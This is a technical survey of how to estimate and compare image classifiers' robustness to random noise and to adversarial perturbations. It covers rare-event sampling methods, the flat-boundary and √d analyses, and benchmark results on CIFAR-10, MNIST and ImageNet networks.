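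A one-in-a-million event is hard to observe directly, but it can be treated as the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. Multi-level splitting estimates the chance of each stage separately. The technique goes back to a 1951 paper on particle transmission, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

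For every noisy copy, let s be the highest score of any rival label minus the score of the original label. The prediction fails when s reaches zero. With uniform noise in a ball, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N noisy copies of x and compute s for each.
2. Find the level L that the top tenth of the copies reach. If it is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Record the share of copies that reach L, and discard the others.
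4. Draw N copies from the survivors, with repetition, to restore the original number.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, and reject any step that would take it outside the ball or below L. This spreads the duplicates over the region where s is at least L.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once L is zero. The product of all the recorded shares is the estimate of p(x).

Suppose the first six levels each keep 10% of the copies, and 30% of the copies at the last stage are failures. The estimate is then 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With N = 10,000, the last stage contains 3,000 failures, whereas plain sampling would need over three million copies to find one on average.

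The random steps take most of the computation, because each needs a pass through the network. With M = 1,000, a level takes ten million passes, so plain sampling needs fewer passes for common failures at settings this high. But the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A probability of 10⁻²⁰, far too small for plain sampling to estimate in practice, takes 20 levels.

If x has no failures, L approaches some value below zero and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, and they stop and report zero when the running product falls below it.

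**Tests on a small network.** The first test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of the 500 properties to be checked could be violated and the other 328 could not. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found a violation of each of the 172 and reported a probability of zero for the others. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest violations. By the 3/n rule, seeing no failure in that many draws only puts the probability below about 3 in 10 billion. A typical splitting run took three seconds, and a typical plain sampling run took about three minutes.

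Webb and colleagues applied their splitting method to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed closely. For the CIFAR-100 network, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for plain sampling. Splitting needed more random steps to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many dimensions as MNIST digits.

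They also followed an MNIST network through certified training that targeted an L∞ radius of up to 0.1. As training went on, they estimated the failure probability p(x) for 50 test images at three radii. At radius 0.1, p(x) was already negligible for most images before certified training began. Training reduced p(x) at radius 0.2, but p(x) at radius 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 rounds. A certificate for radius 0.1 would not have shown the changes at the two larger radii.

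In that experiment the minimum probability was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, but a reported zero is still not a proof. The method finds failures by following rising values of s. If s is nearly flat around x and jumps only in one small region, the top tenth of the copies are no closer to that region than the rest, and the search can miss it, although any failure it does report is certain. Even when the search finds failures, its random steps give only approximate samples at each level, and the errors can accumulate.

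### Importance sampling and its guarantee

Bai and colleagues instead use importance sampling, with a guarantee on its efficiency. This method samples from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

Suppose the noise is a single number u from a standard normal distribution and the network fails when u is at least 5. This happens about once in 3.5 million draws. If the sampler centres the distribution on 5 instead of 0, half the draws are failures. Each failure gets the weight e^(12.5 − 5u), the ratio of its probability density under the original noise to its density under the shifted noise. Averaging these weights over all draws, with zero for every success, gives an unbiased estimate of p(x).

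In high dimensions, the difficulty is choosing the centre. Bai and colleagues use the most probable failure, which they call a dominating point. For Gaussian noise with the same σ in each coordinate, this is the failure closest to x in Euclidean distance, so the first step in estimating p(x) is to find the L2 version of ρ(x).

One centre may not be enough, because failures may also occur in another direction. A draw from the shifted distribution will then occasionally land among them, and its weight can be very large. One such draw can make the estimate far too high, while a run without any will give an estimate that is too low. The algorithm therefore finds the first dominating point, excludes the half-space beyond it, looks for the most probable failure in what remains, and repeats this until no failures are left. It then samples from a mixture of distributions centred on all these points.

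Bai and colleagues study the chance that a network's output exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises and this event becomes rarer, plain sampling needs exponentially more draws to keep the same relative accuracy. They prove that their method avoids this exponential growth for piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks and random forests, when the noise is Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

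The drawback is the search for dominating points, which uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that handles the on/off states of the ReLUs. For a large network, the number of cases explodes, as it does in exact verification. Splitting needs only the network's scores and works for any architecture, but it has no comparable guarantee in practice.

### Between the average and the worst case

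Accuracy under noise weighs every perturbation equally, while robust accuracy depends only on the worst one. Several measures lie between these two, and they are easiest to compare using a loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low score. Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations. The loss is 0.1 for 90 of them, 1 for nine and 6 for the last.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
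| Mean | 0.24 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 0.68 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 5% | 1 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, worst 5% | 2 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 3.79 |
| Maximum | 6 |

**Value-at-risk**, a measure from finance, is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most τ. In the example, 1% of the perturbations have a loss above 1 and 10% have a loss above 0.1, so the value-at-risk for τ = 0.05 is 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, value-at-risk is 1 when p(x) exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, so its average over inputs is one minus the probabilistic accuracy.

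Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. If the highest loss in the example were 600, the value-at-risk would still be 1. **Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst share τ of perturbations. In the example, the worst five have losses of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the CVaR is 2. When the loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, CVaR is p(x)/τ, capped at 1. An image with p(x) = 0.001 therefore has a CVaR of 0.1 at τ = 0.01, although its value-at-risk is zero.

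CVaR is also easier to train on, because it is the lowest value, over all numbers α, of

α + E[max(loss − α, 0)]/τ

In the example, α = 1 gives 1 + 0.05/0.05 = 2. Robey and colleagues adjust α by gradient descent on random perturbations, then adjust the network to reduce the result. This method produced the third row of their CIFAR-10 results. Its lead in probabilistic accuracy is less surprising because it trains on a closely related measure.

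The **q-norm** is the measure that Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), propose. It raises each loss to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q)

When q = 1, the norm is the mean loss. As q grows, the highest losses dominate, and in the limit the norm is the maximum loss, ignoring sets of perturbations that have probability zero. Rice and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness puts too much weight on regions so small that they hardly matter, and that random testing can miss regions that are small but not negligible.

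The average is hard to estimate when q is high. In the example with q = 10, nearly all of it comes from the one perturbation with a loss of 6. A random sample of 50 misses that perturbation about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.8 instead of 3.79. Rice and colleagues solve this with a method similar to splitting. They draw a chain of perturbations from distributions whose density is proportional to the original noise density times loss^t, with t rising from 0 to q, so that high losses become increasingly likely. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the chain. They found trade-offs between ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks that neither extreme of q would have shown.

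Robey and colleagues object that the q-norm takes too much computation for training and that q has no clear meaning. The second objection is persuasive because it is hard to see how anyone would choose between q = 10 and q = 20, whereas an engineer can say whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable.

### The choice of noise and tolerance

All these measures depend on the noise distribution, and researchers usually pick a Gaussian or uniform one for convenience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that the real distribution is rarely known. In earlier papers, the assessor must justify a suitable distribution for each application, which Wang and colleagues think is often infeasible.

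They instead define a set of admissible distributions and report the lowest probability of a correct prediction under any of them. Suppose the noise is a single number between −1 and 1, and the network fails above 0.9. Uniform noise over the whole range gives a failure probability of 5%. If the set also contains uniform noise on any interval at least 0.5 long, the worst choice is the interval from 0.5 to 1, with a failure probability of 20%. If the set contains every distribution on the range, it includes one that always produces 0.95, under which the network always fails.

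Wang and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in general. Their measure is never higher than accuracy under any single admissible distribution and never lower than robust accuracy. If the set of admissible distributions is unrestricted, the measure equals robust accuracy. Its value therefore depends on which distributions are admissible, and choosing them requires the same knowledge of the application that the assessor was supposed to lack. Still, a range of plausible noise is easier to defend than one exact distribution.

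In practice, they train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussians that makes the classifier fail as often as possible. The mixture can depend on the image, just as real noise can be stronger in dark areas. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, these mixtures gave lower figures than the usual noise distributions. The search may miss a worse distribution in the set, as an attack may miss a worse perturbation, so it may overestimate the true minimum but, apart from sampling error, cannot underestimate it.

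Mu and Lim criticize probabilistic accuracy for depending on a tolerance τ. The choice of τ needs justification, as does the significance level used when testing on samples, and a developer can raise the score by choosing a larger τ. Mu and Lim propose tower robustness, which has neither parameter. It is the probability that the network correctly classifies a random point in the ball around a random input. By the tower law of probability, which gives the measure its name, this equals the average of 1 − p(x) over inputs.

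Tower robustness is therefore the same as accuracy under uniform noise. Because it averages over inputs, it needs no tolerance and can't distinguish model A from model B.

Mu and Lim also derive bounds on it from the test results. If a share Q of the images passes the binomial test with tolerance τ and significance level α, the lower bound is

(1 − τ)(Q − α)/(1 + α)

A developer gains little from choosing a large τ here, because the factor 1 − τ lowers the bound as τ grows. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with CVaR had the highest lower bound, over 90.6%, followed by one trained adversarially with PGD, at slightly over 80%. But the bound can be loose. With τ and α both at their default of 0.1, even a network that passes on every image has a lower bound of only 73.6%. Testing the network on one noisy copy of each of 10,000 test images estimates the same quantity to within about one percentage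 point, with far less computation. The bounds are more useful when a verifier has already certified some of the images, because p(x) is zero for these and only the rest need sampling.

The tolerance is harder to avoid when the question is about individual inputs. Robey and colleagues analyse how much the tolerance matters in a simple case with two Gaussian classes, linear classifiers and uniform noise in an L2 ball. For any fixed τ above zero, the extra error from requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero at a rate of 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, while the extra error from requiring full robustness doesn't shrink.

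This is because, in high dimensions, even a small τ requires little distance between the input and the decision boundary. If an image has 3,072 values and the boundary is flat, p(x) is 1% when the boundary is 4.2% of the ball's radius away from the image. At 8.6% of the radius, p(x) falls to one in a million, but full robustness requires a distance of at least the whole radius.

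## Why networks that withstand large noise fail under small chosen perturbations

If the decision boundary near an image is flat, only movement towards it can change the prediction. Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions moves the image a long way, but almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. An attack can direct the whole perturbation towards the boundary, so a much smaller one can change the prediction.

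### The flat-boundary formula

Suppose that the boundary near x is a flat surface at an L2 distance of ρ(x), and that the network misclassifies everything beyond it. The error set is then a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat surface. We can split each Gaussian perturbation into a part parallel to the boundary and a part at right angles to it. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so the part at right angles is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The prediction changes when this variable exceeds ρ(x), which gives

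p(x) = Φ(−ρ(x)/σ)

As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Solving for the distance gives ρ(x) = −σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), the form Ford and colleagues use. Randomized smoothing has the same expression for its certified radius, because a flat boundary is the worst case there. Here the expression gives the exact distance to the network's own boundary, but only if that boundary is flat.

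The number of dimensions d doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines the typical length of the noise, σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula works in both directions:

- **From noise to distance.** If 1% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. The typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times farther.
- **From distance to noise.** If ρ(x) = 0.25 and σ = 0.05, the boundary is five standard deviations away and p(x) is about 3 in 10 million. The typical noise has a length of 2.77, about 11 times that of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

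In the second case, the network would very probably classify all 10,000 noisy copies correctly. In three dimensions there is no such gap, because the noise in the first case would typically have length 0.17, less than the distance of 0.23 to the boundary.

### How noise cancels out

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates the mechanism with an artificial task. Every image contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small constant a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixel values, without using the line's orientation.

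For images of 50 × 50 pixels with a = 0.01, subtracting 0.01 from every pixel of an image in the first class moves it to the boundary, an L2 distance of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes a typical pixel by roughly ten times as much, but the increases and decreases mostly cancel in the sum. The boundary is five standard deviations away, so the noise changes the prediction about once in 3.5 million draws.

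The cancellation depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. A random change in brightness that adds the same amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, changes the prediction 16% of the time.

The geometry explains the ratio between the length of the noise and ρ(x), but not why ρ(x) is small. In this example, ρ(x) is small because the classifier relies on a faint difference in brightness. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard compare this classifier with a quadratic one, which can detect the line's orientation. The smallest perturbation that changes the quadratic classifier's prediction visibly alters the line.

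### The √d law

The same paper shows that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise is greater than its robustness to chosen perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extend this result to curved boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*. They measure how far x must move along a line in a random direction before the prediction changes. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so each unit of movement brings the image only about 1/√d closer to the boundary. The prediction therefore changes at a distance of about √d × ρ(x). The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels.

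This distance is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a single random line. If the boundary is flat, half of all random lines reach it only after more than 1.5 times this distance, and a tenth reach it within 0.6 times this distance.

Fawzi and colleagues also study semi-random noise, in which they choose m directions at random and look for the smallest combination of them that changes the prediction. This is the random line when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m = d. For values of m in between, the required length is about √(d/m) × ρ(x).

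Because of the square root, an attacker gains a lot from being able to combine even a few random directions. Someone who can perturb a CIFAR-10 image in only 31 random directions, about 1% of its dimensions, needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. If ρ(x) is 0.25, that length is about 2.5.

They tested this law on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. The table gives the average ratio of measured to predicted length, with its standard deviation in brackets. A ratio of 1.00 means the prediction was correct on average.

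| Network and dataset | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 (0.06) | 1.01 (0.12) | 1.05 (0.34) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 (0.03) | 1.02 (0.07) | 1.10 (0.19) |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 (0.01) | 1.02 (0.02) | 1.04 (0.06) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 (0.01) | 1.02 (0.03) | 1.04 (0.08) |

The fit is surprisingly good given that the networks are far from linear. However, both lengths come from an attack similar to DeepFool, so each ratio divides one upper bound by another. If the attack overestimated both lengths by the same factor, the error would cancel in the ratio.

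In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, rather than random directions. This left about one direction for every 228 dimensions, but they still found an imperceptible perturbation that made the network label the picture "pineapple".

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, study how large the noise must be to change the label of a fixed share of noisy copies, such as 1.5%. For Gaussian noise and for uniform noise in an L2 ball, this size is again proportional to √d × ρ(x).

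For uniform noise in an L∞ ball, the way a classifier spreads its weight over the pixels determines how much larger the noise must be than the smallest chosen perturbation to change the label. If a linear classifier uses only one pixel, noise only slightly larger than that perturbation already changes the label fairly often. If its weights point in a random direction, the noise must be larger by a factor of about 0.8√d, times a constant that depends on the chosen failure rate.

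Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant of this kind to a linear MNIST classifier. With the same constant, their formula accurately predicted how much uniform noise of several kinds the VGG-19 network withstood on 200 ImageNet photographs. It also correctly predicted that most photographs would keep their label when reduced to about 3 bits.

The prediction was less accurate when they added noise only to nearly white pixels. For photographs with many such pixels, VGG-19 could withstand more noise than the upper limit of 2√d × ρ(x). They suggest this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so the directions of the noise and the boundary are related and don't behave as if chosen at random.

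### How flat the boundary has to be

A slight bend in the boundary matters because noise moves the image far sideways. With σ = 0.05, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image x is about 2.77 away from x, and almost all of that displacement is parallel to a boundary only 0.25 away. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R departs from a flat surface by about s²/(2R). For R = 15.5 this is 0.25, the same as the distance to the boundary. The table shows the effect on p(x).

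| Boundary at a distance of 0.25 from x | p(x) at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Bends around x, like the inside of a sphere of radius 15.5 | About one half |
| Flat | About 3 in 10 million |
| Bends away from x, like the outside of a sphere of radius 15.5 | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

The same ρ(x) is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate under noise up to one half, unless we know something about the curvature.

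Fawzi and colleagues define curvature using balls that touch the boundary from one side without crossing it. They take the largest such ball at each boundary point, and the curvature is one divided by the smallest radius among these balls. Their theorem guarantees the √(d/m) law, up to constant factors, if this smallest radius is at least 5 × (d/m) × ρ(x) times a further factor that is never below 1. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10 and ρ(x) = 0.25, the radius must be at least 3,840. The cube that contains every possible CIFAR-10 image has a diagonal of only 55, so the theorem requires the boundary to be practically flat throughout.

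This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has shown that real networks meet it. Because Fawzi and colleagues consider the curvature too difficult to estimate in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, each containing the direction of the nearest boundary point and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices are nearly straight, except for corners where the boundaries with two different classes meet. The theorem allows such corners because it limits the curvature of the boundary between each pair of classes separately.

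Slices like these are evidence about random noise, since noise moves the image in random directions. They provide much less evidence about the unusual directions in which a boundary may bend sharply.

Franceschi and colleagues use a milder condition. Within some radius of x, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to x than the closest boundary point and the other slightly farther away. The boundary may have any number of kinks between these planes, so the condition suits ReLU networks, whose boundaries are made of flat pieces joined at angles.

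### Why random tests find less in higher dimensions

Sutton and colleagues prove a stronger-sounding result about noise drawn uniformly from an L2 ball of radius ε. If the boundary is flat and ρ(x) is smaller than ε, then

p(x) ≤ ½ (1 − ρ(x)²/ε²)^(d/2)

The errors fill the part of the ball that the boundary cuts off. This part fits inside half of a smaller ball, whose radius is √(ε² − ρ(x)²). In d dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the smaller ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. For a ball with five times the radius of the smallest fatal perturbation, the bound is:

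| Dimensions | Highest possible p(x) when ε = 5ρ(x) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 47% |
| 100 | 6.5% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 6 in 100 million |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Sutton and colleagues conclude that using random noise to find adversarial examples takes exponentially many samples. They extend the argument to boundaries formed by warping a flat surface, as long as the warping isn't too steep.

In the paper's experiments, a few CIFAR-10 images failed under noise from a ball of five times the attack distance, which should be practically impossible according to the last row. This is probably because the boundaries are not flat or the attack overestimated ρ(x). The attack searches along only one gradient direction, so its distances are upper bounds on ρ(x). If the boundary is flat, an attack distance three or four times too large would be enough to produce a failure among 2,000 noisy copies.

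This theorem and Ford and colleagues' formula hold different quantities constant as the dimension d grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, so the noise in each pixel shrinks. Ford and colleagues fix the noise in each pixel, so the total length grows with √d. That is why the failure probability in Ford and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on d, which may seem to conflict with the theorem.

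The table compares the two for a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25, using colour images of three sizes.

| Image size | Dimensions | p(x) with a noise length of 2.77 | p(x) with σ = 0.05 | Noise length with σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 768 | 0.6% | 3 in 10 million | 1.39 |
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 2.77 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 in 10 million | 5.54 |

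Both results are correct, and Sutton and colleagues note that Gaussian noise acts like noise from a ball whose radius grows with √d. The fixed σ is usually more realistic for a camera, because each pixel of the sensor has its own noise. But both calculations hold ρ(x) constant as d grows, and a network trained on larger images may well have a different ρ(x).

Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with a flat boundary between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to this boundary, so the typical ρ(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The component of the noise towards the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the chance of a changed label stays roughly constant, at about one in four when the noise is as long as the ball's radius. If the two halves are a fixed distance apart, the chance again falls exponentially with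 d. The gap therefore protects an image from very small perturbations, but it also makes random tests unlikely to find the somewhat larger ones that change the label.

### How well the formula fits trained networks

Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used a PGD attack to look for the nearest error. According to the formula, that error should be 2.33σ away from the image. They sorted the images into groups of 50 and plotted the group medians, most of which were close to the predicted line.

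This held for ordinary networks and for networks trained on Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The attack may explain part of that deviation because it can only overestimate the distance. The group medians also don't show differences between individual images, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

Results for single images are more uneven. The table compares the predicted distance with the one that PGD found for three images.

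| Image | σ | Share of noisy copies that fail | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet panda | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-10 image labelled "frog" after noise | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| Another CIFAR-10 example | 0.05 | About 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |

The predictions in the last two rows come from applying the formula to the reported failure rates. For the "frog" image, Ford and colleagues print a prediction of 0.081, which matches a failure rate of 2.1% rather than the 0.21% they report, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. With either number, the prediction is within a factor of two of the distance found.

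The panda example shows the risk of relying on one attack. The 0.1% and the 0.189 both refer to the attack's target label, "miniature poodle". When Ford and colleagues let the attack choose any wrong label, it found "indri" at a distance of 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. If that part of the boundary were flat too, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Ford and colleagues mention no such failure rate, so the boundary there is probably far from flat.

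They also averaged a large number of misclassified noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. The network misclassified the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with 2.77 for a typical noisy copy. This is expected if the boundary is flat, because the noise in the misclassified copies shares a small component towards the boundary, and averaging removes most of the rest of the noise.

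A slice through the clean image and two random errors shows the boundary far from the clean image. The boundary can still be close, because both random perturbations run almost parallel to it, so their slice can miss the direction in which it is closest.

### What an error rate under noise implies

Ford and colleagues have a second argument that needs no assumption about the network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality compares all sets that Gaussian noise hits with the same probability. If we enlarge each set by a distance t in every direction, the half-space gains the least probability. So if a share p(x) of noisy copies are errors, the share within a distance t of an error is at least

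Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + t/σ)

If the error rate p(x) is 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the 0.23 to 0.48. Small adversarial perturbations of noisy images must therefore exist unless the error rate under noise is almost exactly zero. For σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 away from a typical noisy image.

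They compared this limit with five networks, running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distance to an error was already close to the highest value the inequality allows. For these networks, the only way to make noisy images much more robust is to reduce the error rate under noise.

The theorem applies to noisy images, but most people care about the clean image. Suppose that a network classifies every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and every point farther away incorrectly. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond that distance. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but ρ(x), the clean image's distance to the nearest error, is 5.71. The flat-boundary formula would give 0.23 for ρ(x).

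No trained network is likely to have such an error set, but the example shows that failures under noise don't prove that an error is close to the clean image. Inferring a nearby error from these failures depends on the measured fit, which is good for typical images and rougher for individual ones. The failures are still strong evidence, and this evidence is often available. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images still had a failure probability of at least 0.1% at that noise level. The formula predicts an error within 0.31 of each of these images.

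We learn much less when a test finds no errors. If 10,000 noisy copies of an image all pass at σ = 0.1, the 95% confidence bound on p(x) implies only that a flat boundary is at least 0.34 away, one-sixteenth of the typical length of the noise. Three million copies without a failure would only increase this to 0.48. If the boundary isn't flat, the test doesn't give a minimum distance, because it can miss a narrow region of errors.

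### The MNIST exception

The flat-boundary picture implies that a network with a larger ρ(x) should make fewer errors under noise. Ford and colleagues found one clear exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small L∞ perturbations but makes more errors than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| Disturbance | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
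| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small displacements of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Gaussian noise in 100 directions only, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |

MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a network can learn to threshold them. Suppose it treats every value below 0.5 as black and every value above as white. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 then has no effect on a pure black or white pixel. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 sometimes exceeds 0.5 in size, and it pushes about 5% of the pixels, or 37 of the 784, across the threshold. The boundary of such a network follows the corners and faces of a cube, so no single flat surface describes it.

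The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that the ordinary MNIST network's boundary is flat. For this row, Ford and colleagues kept only the part of the Gaussian noise that lies in the 100 directions in which MNIST images vary most. If the boundary were flat, removing the rest could only reduce the noise's component towards it, so accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 96.9% to 63.3%. Unless they also enlarged the remaining noise, the boundary must bend considerably in those 100 directions.

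## The same models measured both ways

If decision boundaries are nearly flat, a network can tolerate large random perturbations but fail under much smaller adversarial ones. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both kinds of robustness on the same network, preferably with the same images.

### Random perturbations scaled to the attack

Sutton and colleagues compared the two measures image by image. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a separate small network on each. They did the same with Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and with six classes of German road signs. They also tested ResNet50 and VGG19, two networks already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

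They ran a gradient-based attack on every image and recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from an L2 ball whose radius was a multiple of that length, and counted the image as a failure if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The table gives their results for test images. For the first three datasets, the results are medians over the problems that pair neighbouring classes.

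| Images | Dimensions | Attack succeeded | Of these, failed at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Road signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

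The ImageNet attack rates exceed the networks' clean accuracies of 70.8% and 66.52%, so the rates presumably cover only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

The last three columns are not failure probabilities, because an image with a p(x) of one in a thousand has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws. The average p(x) behind the 40.57% may therefore be tiny. For an image that never fails in 2,000 draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on p(x) is 0.15%.

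Sutton and colleagues also scale the noise to the length of each image's adversarial perturbation. If perturbations half as long could fool the network, they would test it with noise half as long. Their results therefore describe the ratio between the two kinds of perturbation and give little information about how much noise a network can withstand. This limitation matters most for ImageNet. For the panda photograph that Ford and colleagues attacked on another network, a perturbation of length 0.189 produced the target label. Random noise ten times as long changes a typical value in such a photograph by about 0.005, little more than one of its 256 brightness levels. It would be surprising if noise that faint caused many images to be misclassified.

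The failure rates don't fit a flat boundary well. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cross it in about 1.5 of every 100 million draws, so hardly any image should fail in 2,000 draws, yet 40% did. The attack may have overestimated the distances, and perturbations 1.6 times longer than necessary would be enough to explain the 40%. Overestimated distances can't explain the Fashion MNIST result, where only 57% of images failed at ten times the distance. A flat boundary there would make about 99% fail, and a closer one would make even more fail. Unless Sutton and colleagues weakened the noise by clipping it to the valid brightness range, the boundary must bend away from many of those images.

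### Three ways to train one network

*PRBench* compares networks trained in different ways under the same noise. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets, using ten architectures and 13 training methods. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, under AutoAttack and under noise drawn uniformly from an L∞ ball.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under noise, radius 0.03 | Accuracy under noise, radius 0.12 |
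|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Training on noise improves accuracy under noise and has no visible effect on accuracy under attack. Adversarial training improves both, but it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises training time from 3 to 30 seconds per pass through the training set. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across datasets and architectures. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks tolerate noise without separate training for it, and they suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target noise alone.

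### Counting every image

That conclusion depends on which images are counted. The noise figures in *PRBench* cover only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise. This excludes 16% of the test images for the adversarially trained network and 5% for the standard network.

Multiplying each noise figure by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network gets right both with and without noise. The next table lists this share for uniform and Gaussian noise, and adds a network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise.

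| Training | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Uniform noise, radius 0.12 | Gaussian noise, radius 0.08 | Gaussian noise, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 44.6% | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| On uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 46.4% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 79.6% | 86.1% | 65.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

At radius 0.03, the standard network classifies nine percentage points more of the test images correctly than the adversarially trained one, but at radius 0.12 it classifies 35 points fewer correctly. The network trained on Gaussian noise ties with the adversarially trained one under the strongest uniform noise and beats it under the weaker noise in the table. Adversarial training has a clear lead only under the strongest Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training beats noise training in all these settings,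 but this is true only for the images that each network classified correctly before noise was added.

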